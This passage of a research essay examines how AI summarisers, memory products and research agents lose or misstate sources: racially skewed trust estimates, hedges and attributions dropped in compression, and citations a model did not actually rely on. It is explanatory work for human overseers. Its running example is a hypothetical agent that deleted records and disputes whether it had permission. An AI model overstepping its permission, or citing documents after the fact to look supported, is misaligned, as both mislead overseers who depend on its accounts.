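Better source discernment may not be good if it means judging people by who they are. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility. A ranking that puts governments above individuals could cause this kind of harm. Suppose an asylum applicant says that the police in her country detained her, and her government says they did not. A model that favours official sources would give more weight to the denial, which comes from the institution she is accusing. Schuster and colleagues regard trust in institutions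 as generally good, but they point out that powerful interests can capture institutions and that marginalised individuals are sometimes more credible than the official view.

The most direct evidence on race comes from Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*. Their experiment uses two urns, one containing mostly red chips and the other mostly blue ones. A model gets one chip and another participant's report about a second chip from the same urn, and has to judge which urn they came from. The reports are true 80% of the time, but the researchers don't tell the model this, so it has to estimate the participant's reliability from a short description, such as "a Black male professor". An estimate of 0.5 makes the report worthless, like a source with r = 0 in the earlier arithmetic.

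The researchers ran 6,600 English sessions with 10 configurations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The most extreme case was GPT-5.6 Luna with high reasoning effort. Given otherwise identical evidence, it treated the report as worthless in 46% of sessions when the participant was described as Black and 9% when the participant was described as white.

When the same model assessed the participant, it gave Black participants slightly more trust on average than white ones, 0.85 against 0.81. Anyone who checked only those sessions would conclude that the model, if anything, favoured Black participants. But over all sessions, average trust was 0.69 for Black participants and 0.78 for white ones. Higher trust in the assessed sessions can also offset more frequent setting aside of reports. The model set aside a Black male professor's report in 27% of sessions and a white male professor's in 10%,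 but average trust was 0.77 for both.

This pattern doesn't hold for every language model. Claude Opus 5 never discarded a report and gave Black participants slightly more trust. GPT-5.6 Terra discarded white participants' reports somewhat more often. Even harmless descriptions, such as "left-handed", could make a model more likely to discard a report. Arnold and colleagues think this happens because training teaches models not to use race in their judgements, and some models respond by discarding the person's report along with the description. The models' written reasons are weak evidence for this explanation, because the same reason appeared with very different estimates.

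The obvious fixes made the problem worse. When the researchers told Luna, at low reasoning effort, that the participant's reports were not always accurate, the share it set aside rose from 34% to 72% for Black participants and from 13% to 37% for white participants. When they told it to treat the description as irrelevant, it set aside between 63% and 93% of reports from every group, including participants with no description.

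Feedback helped in a longer version of the game, where the researchers scored the model's estimates and revealed after each round whether the report had been true. By the last of 12 rounds, the gap in trust between Black and white participants with identical records had fallen below 0.02 in four of the five configurations tested. Scoring without revealing the truth made most of the models discard more reports. Overseers can rarely provide this kind of feedback because they often never learn which sources were right.

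Removing all source information would not resolve the objection, because the model would rely instead on cues that are no fairer. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition had an even stronger effect when neither side had a named source, which favours whoever can publish the same claim most often. Removing the sources would also hide differences that matter, such as whether the engineer was in a position to know about the permission.

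It is better for the model to show the cue than to act on it silently. If a model sets aside a report because of who made it, the report may never appear in the summary, and the overseer has no reason to suspect an omission. If the summary includes the report and describes its source, the overseer can disagree with the model's weighting, and a colleague or a court can later question the overseer's own weighting. The description should include only what bears on the claim, such as the source's access, record and motive. In the urn game, a participant's race has no bearing on the colour of a chip, and including it in a summary would give the human reader the same opportunity for prejudice as the model.

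Even when a summary shows the cues, the model still has to judge what to leave out of a long file. The last thing it should cut is conflicting claims about the point the overseer has to decide.

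## How rewriting turns reports into facts

A summariser has to cut something, and words about sources are easy to cut. For example, "A colleague told me that the agent had no permission" can be shortened to "The agent had no permission". The shorter sentence reads naturally and still answers the question most readers have, but it presents a second-hand report as a fact.

### Why source cues are easy to lose

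Systems compress text because language models need more computation to process longer inputs. Kwon argues in *FACTWASH* that developers judge compression methods by how well the model then does its task, how fast it runs and how much text it must process. A method that keeps the answer but omits who gave it does well on all three. If a test asks whether Alice got a promotion, "someone said Alice was promoted" earns no more credit than "Alice was promoted" and is two words longer. The two versions also get the same factuality score.

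English grammar makes it easier to lose the source of a claim. An English sentence needs a tense, but phrases that show how the speaker knows, such as "reportedly", "I saw" and "she says", are optional. Other languages have evidentials, which are grammatical markers for the source of knowledge, like the Turkish past-tense endings in Karakaş and Şimşek's experiment. In Tuyuca, a language of the north-west Amazon, a speaker who says that a man played football has to choose one of five verb endings, depending on whether the speaker saw him play, heard the game, saw traces such as his footprints, heard about it from someone else, or is assuming it.

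A Tuyuca summary of the deletion file would need such an ending on "had no permission". The ending wouldn't identify the engineer or her colleague, and a careless writer could choose the wrong ending. But readers would notice a missing ending because it is a grammatical mistake, whereas an English sentence that omits its source looks normal.

### Checking a rewrite against its original

FACTWASH, which Kwon released as free software in August 2026, compares a memory with the conversation it came from before an AI agent stores it. It does not check whether the memory is true. The program matches each sentence in the memory to the source sentence that shares the most words with it, then runs seven checks. In the invented example of Alice's promotion, the conversation contains "someone said" and the memory has no equivalent, so the memory has lost its attribution.

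| Check | Problem | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | The source denied something that the memory asserts | "She isn't an admin" becomes "She is an admin" |
| Condition | An "if" has gone | "She can deploy if Sam agrees" becomes "She can deploy" |
| Hedge | The source was unsure and the memory is certain | "She's probably an admin" becomes "She is an admin" |
| Attribution | The person who said it has gone | "Sam says she's an admin" becomes "She is an admin" |
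| Time | The source gave a date and the memory doesn't | "She became an admin in May" becomes "She is an admin" |
| Missing basis | The memory keeps a conclusion without the figures behind it | "$40 plus $60 makes $100" becomes "The total is $100" |
| Broken total | The remaining figures no longer add up to the total | "$40 plus $60 makes $100" becomes "$40; total $100" |

If the program can't match a stored sentence to anything in the source, it marks the sentence as uncheckable and doesn't pass it.

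The program uses word lists to find negations, conditions, hedges and attributions. Kwon tested these lists on 105,596 sentences from biomedical texts, encyclopaedia articles and news, in which other researchers had already marked the relevant words. The scores come from documents that Kwon hadn't used to improve the lists. False alarms lower precision, missed cases lower recall, and F1 combines the two.

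| Cue | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Conditions | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Hedges | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Attribution | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

Recall is high for negation because English has few explicit ways to say "not". Kwon searched the practice documents for missing terms under a fixed rule and found only three. Adding them raised recall from 0.88 to 0.94. For attribution, the same search raised recall only from 0.42 to 0.49, and the remaining misses had little in common. People mark claims as second-hand or uncertain with so many phrases, such as "scuttlebutt" or "my sense is", that no list can include them all.

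Adding more terms to the word list didn't help much with new phrasings. Kwon wrote a set of unusual hedges and attributions and added forty terms to catch them, which raised recall on that set from 25% to 92%. On a new set of similar cases, recall was 14%. Three more rounds of additions raised it to 29%, or four cases out of 14. One round added "say" to a list that already contained "says" and "said".

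Kwon concludes that a developer can predict whether a word list will work by checking if the cues form a closed set. That conclusion is based on four kinds of cue in one language, and conditions fit it only moderately well. Few words express conditions, but those words have other uses, as in "subject to change". The negation list also misses indirect denials such as "failed to" and "lacks".

In the deletion file, the nine-word summary would probably pass the attribution check because "Staff confirmed" is an attribution, even though it is wrong. The program would probably also fail to detect that the agent's denial is missing, because it starts from the sentences in the memory, and none of them corresponds to the denial.

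### Asking a model one narrow question

A language model can detect hedges and attributions without a complete list of phrases. Kwon gave Claude Haiku 4.5 one sentence at a time and asked only whether it contained a hedge or an attribution, and which words showed this. The program rejected any answer that quoted words not in the sentence. On 200 sentences for each type of cue, the model's recall was 0.79 for hedges and 0.60 for attributions, compared with 0.62 and 0.45 for the word list, with about the same precision. All 400 questions cost 16 cents in total.

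An alternative to word lists is to show a model both texts and ask whether the memory would mislead a later reader. Kwon tried this on 44 memories from real extraction systems, 20 of which a human labeller had called misleading. The word lists caught 19 of the 20, with seven false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught six with no false alarms, and the larger Claude Sonnet 5 caught ten with one. The models' explanations show that they passed misleading memories for preserving "the core fact", which a memory can do even when it omits the source.

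The comparison favors the word lists, because Kwon reports the same precision and recall for the memories used to set the program's matching threshold. The result reversed on 46 memories with deliberately unusual wording, where Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 24 of the 26 bad ones and the word lists caught 15, both without false alarms. The models might also have done better with a differently worded question.

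Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) also found in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* that narrow questions help. They had Qwen3-235B score texts on many specific criteria and trained a small model to turn these scores into a verdict on whether each text was faithful to its source. Balanced accuracy on news summaries averaged 74.9% across eight languages, against 70.1% when Qwen gave a verdict directly. Earlier checklist methods reached about 72%, so some of the gain probably came from the training. The verdict covered faithfulness in general, and a summary can be faithful in that sense but still omit who said what.

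Kwon's narrow question also helped less in practice than on isolated sentences. In the released program, the model can only cancel alarms raised by the word lists. When Kwon let it raise its own alarms on real memories, it raised three, all of them wrong.

### How often stored memories lose their source

To find out how common the problem is, Kwon had a model extract 1,415 memories from email threads of the energy company Enron, then labelled 101 of them without seeing the program's verdicts. Of the 94 usable ones, 29 were bad. Only two of the 29 (7%) had lost a hedge, an attribution, a negation or a limit on the claim's scope. The other 27 contained claims that were wrong, invented or inferred, so the main problem was what the model had added. For example, one email asked Lynn and Steve whether the logistics department could build a report, and the model turned this into a memory that Lynn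 worked with Steve in logistics.

A smaller set of memories came from conversations that Kwon wrote to contain hearsay, and 11 of its 20 bad memories (55%) had lost information of this kind. Both percentages are shares of the bad memories, not of all memories, and the 55% is an upper limit for such conversations because Kwon included the hearsay deliberately. Kwon was the only labeller, and gave the same label in 28 of 40 cases when relabelling them. The difference between the two sets is large enough that some labelling noise would not erase it, but the sets also differ in more than subject matter.

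Kwon also ran the program on an unmodified version of mem0, a memory product for AI agents. Ten of the inputs were hedged hearsay, and five were confident statements with a clear source. mem0 produced eight memories from the hearsay, and the program flagged five of them. It also wrongly flagged one of the five confident statements. With only eight memories, the true flag rate for hearsay could be anywhere from 31% to 86%, and a flag doesn't prove that the source was lost. The stored text is more convincing evidence. mem0 turned "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg" into a statement that Alice had been promoted around late July or early August 2026, which removed the mention of a rumour and added dates that weren't in the input.

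An earlier paper, *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026), compared memory systems. Both mem0 and LangMem turned all five versions of a hedged remark about Alice into a flat statement, while a store that kept every message word for word preserved the hedge. Changing the model that wrote mem0's memories made little difference, as all four models tested removed the hedge in at least four cases out of five.

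A third product, Zep, preserved hedges better than sources. In tests with twelve invented people, it never restated "probably an admin" as fact. But it removed the source from an attributed claim all twelve times, and restated "rumor has it" claims as fact eleven times. It kept the original message next to the new statement, so a reader could still find the rumor.

Keeping a word like "reportedly" may not be enough if the next reader is a model. Kwon gave five models the false memory that Alice was an administrator and had them decide access requests. With the flat statement, they wrongly granted 81% of requests. With "probably an admin", they granted 0 to 40%, depending on the model. With "reportedly an admin", four of the five still granted 81%. In Jhang's experiment, too, models gave only modestly less weight to a claim worded as "someone said that". The models in these tests seem to treat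 reported speech more as style than as a warning.

### News answers

Attributions matter a great deal in news, where most of what a journalist reports is what somebody else claims. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, covers 2,709 answers to news questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries collected the answers in May and June 2025 and rated them. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers overall, with rates of 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. This category covers several faults, including links that don't support the answer and answers without any links.

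A separate rating comes closer to measuring how often opinions and claims are presented as facts. The journalists found significant problems with distinguishing opinion from fact in 6% of answers. When asked what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. Its source was an interview with a Czech politician, Alexandr Vondra. Copilot also presented the White House's account of how it had calculated its tariffs as a straightforward explanation, although several economists had refuted it.

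A summary can also make a number misleading by changing the total it is compared with. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. A reader of ChatGPT's sentence would conclude that climate change had no effect on the other 194 events, but nobody had studied 190 of them in detail.

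Some answers attributed claims to broadcasters that hadn't made them. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis linking climate change to forest fires, but the claim came from a researcher at Imperial College London whom ZDF had quoted. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Viktor Orbán's critics because SVT had reported on the criticism. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that he hadn't, according to the broadcaster.

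The audit has some weaknesses. The journalists asked the assistants to use reporting from the journalists' own organisations where possible, and BBC/EBU suggest this may have led Gemini to name broadcasters whose reporting it hadn't used. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), an EBU manager has complained that AI companies make bylines invisible to audiences, and the union wants enforceable rules on AI-generated news.

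The assistants had also been improving. The share of BBC-rated answers with significant problems telling opinion from fact fell from 12% in December 2024 to 3% about six months later, although the two rounds used slightly different methods. The models in the audit are now old, and newer tests mostly measure something else. For example, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the day's BBC News articles in February 2026. The best four got over 90% right, though accuracy was lower when chatbots had to write their own answers.

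One sample question is about how many detainees had moved from Syria to Iraq, a figure the article attributed to a spokesman. A chatbot gets full marks for choosing the right number, even if it would leave out the spokesman when writing its own answer. A chatbot could therefore score highly on such a test however often it drops attributions.

### Summaries of science

Rewriting can also turn a scientific observation about particular people at a particular time into a general claim. For example, "the drug helped 60% of patients in this trial" can become "the drug helps patients", which is an inference from the observation. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, counted three changes of this kind: from a finding about a limited group to a statement about a whole category, from the past tense to the present, and from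 a result to a recommendation.

"Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research" compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts. Telling the model to work step by step raised the number to 75, and telling it to avoid inaccuracies raised it to 80. The accuracy instruction also increased broad conclusions in summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. An overseer who adds "be accurate" to a prompt may therefore get a summary that overstates the evidence more.

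DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B added broad conclusions in 26 to 73% of cases, depending on the prompt and the texts, while Claude models added the fewest. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, although the newest ones tested were from early 2025. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower when the researchers set the models to produce their least random output.

Compression alone doesn't explain the result, because people also compress when they summarize. Peters and Chin-Yee also looked at summaries of 100 medical articles that experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. These summaries were not clearly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'.

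Some of the broad statements may be true. The study used the original text as its standard and didn't examine whether the evidence justified broader claims than the text made. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compares how laypeople, scientists and models interpret statements such as "the drug helps patients", and raises the possibility that models overuse such statements because they find them too credible. DeepSeek-V3.1 often defended its ratings by pointing to established knowledge or related findings. That can be a good reason to believe a claim, but in a summary of one paper it brings in other sources without telling the reader.

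The papers themselves may also contain less hedging than before. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging language in abstracts on machine learning and language processing fell by 22.8% after researchers began using language models, while assertive language stayed about the same. This is consistent with models removing hedges when they help with writing, but writing fashions in a fast-growing field could also have changed. If models are the cause, a summariser may start from a text that an earlier model has already made to sound more certain than its author was.

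### Repeated rewriting

A long-running agent may compress its memory many times. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) simulates this by halving the memory five times in a row, which leaves about 3% of the original. The paper argues that a method which treats every kind of information alike can't guarantee that constraints on the agent will survive. Such a method can't guarantee that sources will survive either. If the phrase "a colleague told me" has an 80% chance of surviving each rewrite, it has a 33% chance of surviving five.

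A rewrite can remove a source, but later rewrites can't restore it without the original text. Comparing each version with the previous one therefore reveals the loss only at the step where it happens. After that, both versions read "the agent had no permission", so comparing them doesn't reveal the missing source.

Kwon used FACTWASH to trace three chains of rewrites. Where the wording stayed within the program's lists, FACTWASH flagged the step where the last cue disappeared. In a chain of paraphrases, the wording drifted so far that the program couldn't match the sentences and marked them as uncheckable. An overseer who sees that label should go back to the original.

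A report rewritten as a flat statement becomes more misleading when it goes out of date. In Kwon's tests with mem0 and LangMem, Alice had been an administrator but had since lost the role. When someone mentioned the change later in the same conversation, both products updated the memory, and the agent relying on it wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened elsewhere, both kept the old fact with no sign that it might be out of date. The agent then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 with LangMem, even though nobody had lied or made a mistake in the conversation. A memory that read "someone mentioned in May that Alice is an admin" would at least have given the agent a reason to check.

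### Why a missing source is hard to notice

If a summary shortens "HR confirmed that Alice is an administrator" to "Alice is an administrator", its reader no longer knows to check with HR and can't tell that a source was left out.

Checking each statement in the summary against the file doesn't help much, because the engineer's message does support "no permission". To discover that the summary leaves out her colleague, a checker has to start from the file and check how the summary treats each source. That takes longer, and a reader who has only the summary can't do it.

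Checking in that direction also produces many false alarms, because most omissions are harmless. On the Enron emails, only about a third of the memories FACTWASH flagged were bad. On machine-written news summaries, it blocked 37.5% of the sentences that three human annotators had all accepted. Kwon points out that dropping "according to the AP" may be appropriate in a news summary but is not in a memory.

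Some harmful omissions look exactly like harmless ones. "Alice can access the test server" might become "Alice has server access", which overstates her access. Kwon tried flagging every memory that dropped a describing word like "test", but the rule flagged 86 of the 89 memories that were fine. Whether the missing word matters depends on how someone will use the memory, and the program has only the text to go on.

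## What a citation in a generated summary shows

When a rewrite drops its sources, adding citations can let the reader of the summary go back to the file. But a citation can fail in four ways. The cited source may not exist, it may not support the sentence, the model may not have relied on it, or it may be a poor source for the claim.

In the deletion file, a citation can avoid the first three failures and still mislead. Suppose a summary reads "According to an engineer, the agent had no permission" and links to the ticket. The ticket exists, it contains the engineer's message, and the model took the sentence from it, so changing the ticket would change the summary. But the ticket holds only a copy of that message, which itself repeats a colleague's remark. A reader who sees a link to the company's issue tracker may well assume that someone investigated and recorded the result. A reader who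 opens the link would see the remark, but might still not learn that the ticket is a copy or that the agent disagrees.

### Whether the source exists

Early chatbots often invented references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Newer research agents, which search the web before they write, invent far fewer. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), five of the seven agents tested, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, invented none. But a list of real citations can still be a poor sample of the evidence. Opus 4.8 found more of the articles on an expert reading list than any other agent, yet it recovered only 54% of them on average, and between 37% and 74% in individual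 runs.

Invented references also reach published work. An audit of 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences found them in 0.28% of papers in 2024 and 2.59% in 2025. They are hard to count because a reference that nobody can find may still be real. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) therefore compares the current rate of unmatched references with the rate before language models existed and treats only the excess as a sign of invention.

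Automatic checkers make the same mistake. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) examines how they handle legal citations missing from CourtListener, a database of court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them as invented. An agent running on Opus 4.8 flagged 11%, because it usually looked for the opinion elsewhere.

Real links also stop working. By 2014, more than 70% of the web links in the *Harvard Law Review* and half of those in US Supreme Court opinions no longer led to the original content. A web archive can show whether a dead link once worked, which helps distinguish real links from invented ones.

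A summary can cite a real document but quote a passage that does not appear in it. Wright, Mujahid and colleagues (2025), in *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization*, had models copy out passages from long documents as evidence for their summaries. Only 11% of GPT-4o mini's passages matched the source word for word, although 96% had a continuous match covering at least half of the passage. A program can catch this fault with a simple text search for the exact words in the source.

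### How researchers measure support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets out a standard called "attributable to identified sources". A statement meets it if a typical listener would agree with the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source passage and s is the statement. The statement must first make sense by itself. "He was 25 years old" doesn't, but "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released" does. A passage that gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date supports the second statement, because a listener can work out his age from the two dates.

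Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left source quality out of the standard and assumed that whoever builds the system will choose trustworthy sources. A listener might well accept "According to the ticket, the agent had no permission". If so, the standard allows the summary to state flatly that the agent had no permission, because the words "according to the ticket" are part of the test and need not appear in the summary.

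Human listeners are slow and expensive, so Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the test in a benchmark called ALCE. They replaced the listener with a model trained to judge whether one text implies another. ALCE gives two scores:

- Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages, read together, fully support. A sentence with no citation scores 0.
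- Citation precision is the share of citations that are useful. A citation scores 0 if its sentence lacks full support. It also scores 0 if its passage doesn't support the sentence alone and the other cited passages support it without help.

Here is the calculation for a three-sentence summary of the deletion file, assuming that the checker accepts the engineer's second-hand remark as support for the second sentence:

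| Sentence | Citations | Recall | Precision of each citation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent deleted the records. | Log, ticket | 1 | Log 1, ticket 0 |
| According to an engineer, it had no permission. | Message, ticket | 1 | Message 1, ticket 1 |
| The agent states that it had permission. | None | 0 | None to score |

Recall is 2/3, or 67%, and precision is 3/4, or 75%. The ticket scores 0 in the first row because it doesn't mention the deletion and the log is enough on its own.

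A developer can raise both scores to 100% by removing the ticket from the first sentence and deleting the third sentence, but the overseer would then no longer see the agent's denial. Adding a citation to the third sentence instead of deleting it would keep the denial, but the developer's scores would be no higher for choosing it. The ticket gets full marks in the second row although it is a copy. Gao and colleagues chose not to penalise redundant citations because people often cite extra sources to make a claim more credible, but a copy doesn't justify that extra credibility.

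In 2023, Gao and colleagues tested a version of ChatGPT that reached 74% citation recall and 73% citation precision on factual questions. On questions that needed longer explanations, citations did not fully support about half of the answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

### Scores for research agents in 2026

*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models as research agents and separately checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the claim. According to *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), scores for working links and relevant pages stayed high, while scores for factual support were much lower. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports that factual support fell by about 42% as the agents' research grew from 2 tool calls to 150. An overseer who clicks on a link and skims the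 page would probably not notice this decline.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for where citations go wrong in the three open-source research systems that led a public ranking in May 2026. In each system, searcher agents condense web pages, researcher agents write notes from the results, and an orchestrator agent assembles the report. They compared sampled sentences from each agent with the input that agent had received. They counted an error if the input didn't support the sentence, if the sentence relied on uncited material, or if the agent had dropped some or all of the necessary citations.

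| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searcher's summaries | 62% | 1% | 15% |
| Researcher | 71% | 47% | 50% |
| Chapter writer | – | 62% | – |
| Orchestrator | 31% | 17% | 93% |

The searchers in MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit summarise one document at a time, while AI-Q's searcher summarises all the results of a query together. Most sources seem to get lost when documents are combined, although the systems also use different models. TrajectoryKit runs entirely on a small model, which may explain its orchestrator's 93%.

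These rates count citation errors as well as hallucinations, so they don't measure how often statements are false. In AI-Q, 85% of the errors in the final reports came from the orchestrator, and only about 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations. The rest were citation errors, where the content came from the input but its source was missing or incomplete. The percentages are also rough, since the automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

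Shortening the material beforehand causes similar damage. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that compressing retrieved text harms citations more than it harms answers.

### Models as judges of citations

Most of these scores depend on a model's judgement of whether a passage supports a claim. Leung and colleagues tested eight models as judges, using a report on 25 topics with deliberate errors in many of its claims. One claim calls the Taylor series a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that correctly calls it infinite. The cited page is on the right topic, so a judge should pass it for relevance but fail it for support.

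People reviewed the labels for all 624 pairs of claims and citations. On factual support, the judges' F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and no judge was clearly best. The cheap GPT-5 mini did best on relevance. Judges with similar F1 scores could make opposite errors, with some accepting more bad citations and others rejecting more good ones. An overseer's staff should find out which errors their judge makes, because a strict judge may remove real evidence and a lenient one lets unsupported claims through.

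*CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of strictness, in which GPT-4o judged citations from computer science papers. Every citation it accepted was correct, but it rejected more than 80% of the correct ones when given only the cited paper's abstract, and more than 60% when given the full text. Small differences in terminology were enough to cause errors.

The CiteGuard agent can search inside papers and read the text around a claim before it decides on a citation. In a test on 130 excerpts, each with a citation removed, the agent had to find the missing paper. With DeepSeek-R1 it found 68.1% of them, and people found 69.2%. With GPT-4o it found 45%, compared with 35% for an earlier agent using the same model.

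The human score is a reminder that a claim can have several good citations. When experts reviewed CiteGuard's suggestions, they accepted many papers that the original authors hadn't cited. Newer models have also outperformed the ones Choi and colleagues tested, and guessing which paper an author cited is a different task from checking a summary against a file. But their main finding probably still applies, which is that a judge needs enough context to understand both the claim and the source, and a single retrieved passage often doesn't provide it.

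### Whether the model used the source

A correct citation can still be unfaithful, as when a model answers from memory and then cites a document that supports the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*.

The researchers tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents, on questions about Wikipedia. The model first answered with citations, stating, for example, that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The researchers then added the words "Carl Weathers" to a document that didn't support the answer, such as a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and asked again. If the model now cited that document for the same words, they counted it as post-rationalisation.

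| Document that received the words | New answers with the same words | Altered document cited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant, but not cited before | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited before for another statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The paper's abstract says that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". That figure comes from the second row, where the researchers had tampered with a document that the model already treated as relevant, so it doesn't mean that 57% of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

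The 12% is easier to interpret because nobody could learn about *Rocky* from Nixon's speech, whereas a passage about the film with "Carl Weathers" at the end might reasonably look like partial evidence. Wallat and colleagues checked for this by giving the model only the altered document. It produced the original words in 14 to 21% of cases, compared with 30 to 43% when given documents it had originally cited. Most of the altered documents therefore probably didn't contain the answer, but some may have given the model a useful hint.

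The experiment shows that the model is more likely to cite a document that contains matching words. It is weaker evidence that the answers came from memory, because the model could have taken the actor's name from a good document and then also cited the altered document.

### Objections to inferring reliance from behaviour

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, argue that no test of inputs and outputs can settle the matter, since a model may write identical text whether it used the document or not. They looked inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, while it answered questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" In one run it had a document about Uganda, and in the other an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones changed the decision to cite.

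The values at the word "Uganda" in the question mattered a great deal, even though the question was the same in both runs. The values at the answer mattered less than the researchers expected. They conclude that whether the model cites depends largely on whether it detects the same name in the document and the question, in a process that runs alongside the one producing the answer. This fits Wallat and colleagues' result, but it comes from one small model and very simple questions.

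In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) also studied behaviour, but with a more direct test. They changed a number, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages. A model that repeated the changed number relied on the passages, and one that gave the original relied on memory. Across six open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory. The four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters attached citations to 89 to 100% of the claims from memory, about as often as to claims from the passages.

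The rates depend on details of the test. Qwen2.5-7B relied on memory for 4.6% of claims when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, and for 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. An early version of the test changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could read the true year in a title like "2016 Summer Olympics". This mistake roughly doubled the measured rates.

A model may also use a passage but reject an altered date in it that looks wrong. In about a quarter of its answers, the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave both the passage's date and the date from its training, and said the source seemed mistaken. An overseer would want this response, but the original scoring rule had no category for it.

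Abbas and colleagues also found that an automatic support checker couldn't distinguish between claims from memory and claims from the passages. They had removed the true date from every passage, so the citations for claims from memory pointed to text that contradicted them. The checker failed to detect the contradictions, which means it misjudged citation correctness. Abbas and colleagues explain the result differently, saying that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That must be right in ordinary use, since a passage that supports a claim does so whether or not the model read it, but it doesn't explain this result.

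Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model that uses its own memory should name that memory as a source. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, trained models to do this and to add a confidence score. Labeling a sentence this way would warn an overseer that nothing in the file supports it. But the label is still the model's own account of what it did, so it has the same weakness as the agent's statement about its permission.

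### Removing parts of the input

Another approach is to delete a passage and see whether the model still gives the same answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes random sets of sentences from the input and measures how probable the original answer is after each removal. It then fits a simple model in which each sentence adds to or subtracts from that probability, and scores each sentence by the size of its contribution. In one example, 32 runs were enough to score 98 sentences.

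This method can find sources that an ordinary citation would miss. Suppose a summary of the deletion file contains the unsupported claim that a manager refused permission. A search for supporting passages would find nothing, but ContextCite could still identify the engineer's message as the passage that the model misread. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used it to detect text that someone had planted in the input to control the answer.

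Copies are a problem here too, because if the model needs only one of the message and the ticket, removing either alone changes nothing and both look unimportant. ContextCite partly avoids this because about a quarter of its random runs lack both. But it would give each copy roughly half the credit, so the overseer would see two moderately influential sources when there is only one.

Removing passages also doesn't reliably show whether a claim came from memory or from the passages. When Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B, it did no better than chance at identifying claims that came from memory. Comparing the probability the model gave the disputed number with and without the passages worked better, but more than half of the claims it flagged were false alarms, mainly because this comparison detects what the model already knew. Of 220 claims that Qwen2.5-7B could have made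 without the passages, it followed the altered passage in 191.

Citations also don't show what else the model retrieved. According to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), ChatGPT cited 13% of the search results it retrieved in real conversations, DeepSeek 34% and Grok 2%. Many of the uncited results were probably irrelevant, but a reader can't tell whether any shaped the answer or contradicted it.

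### Citing during or after writing

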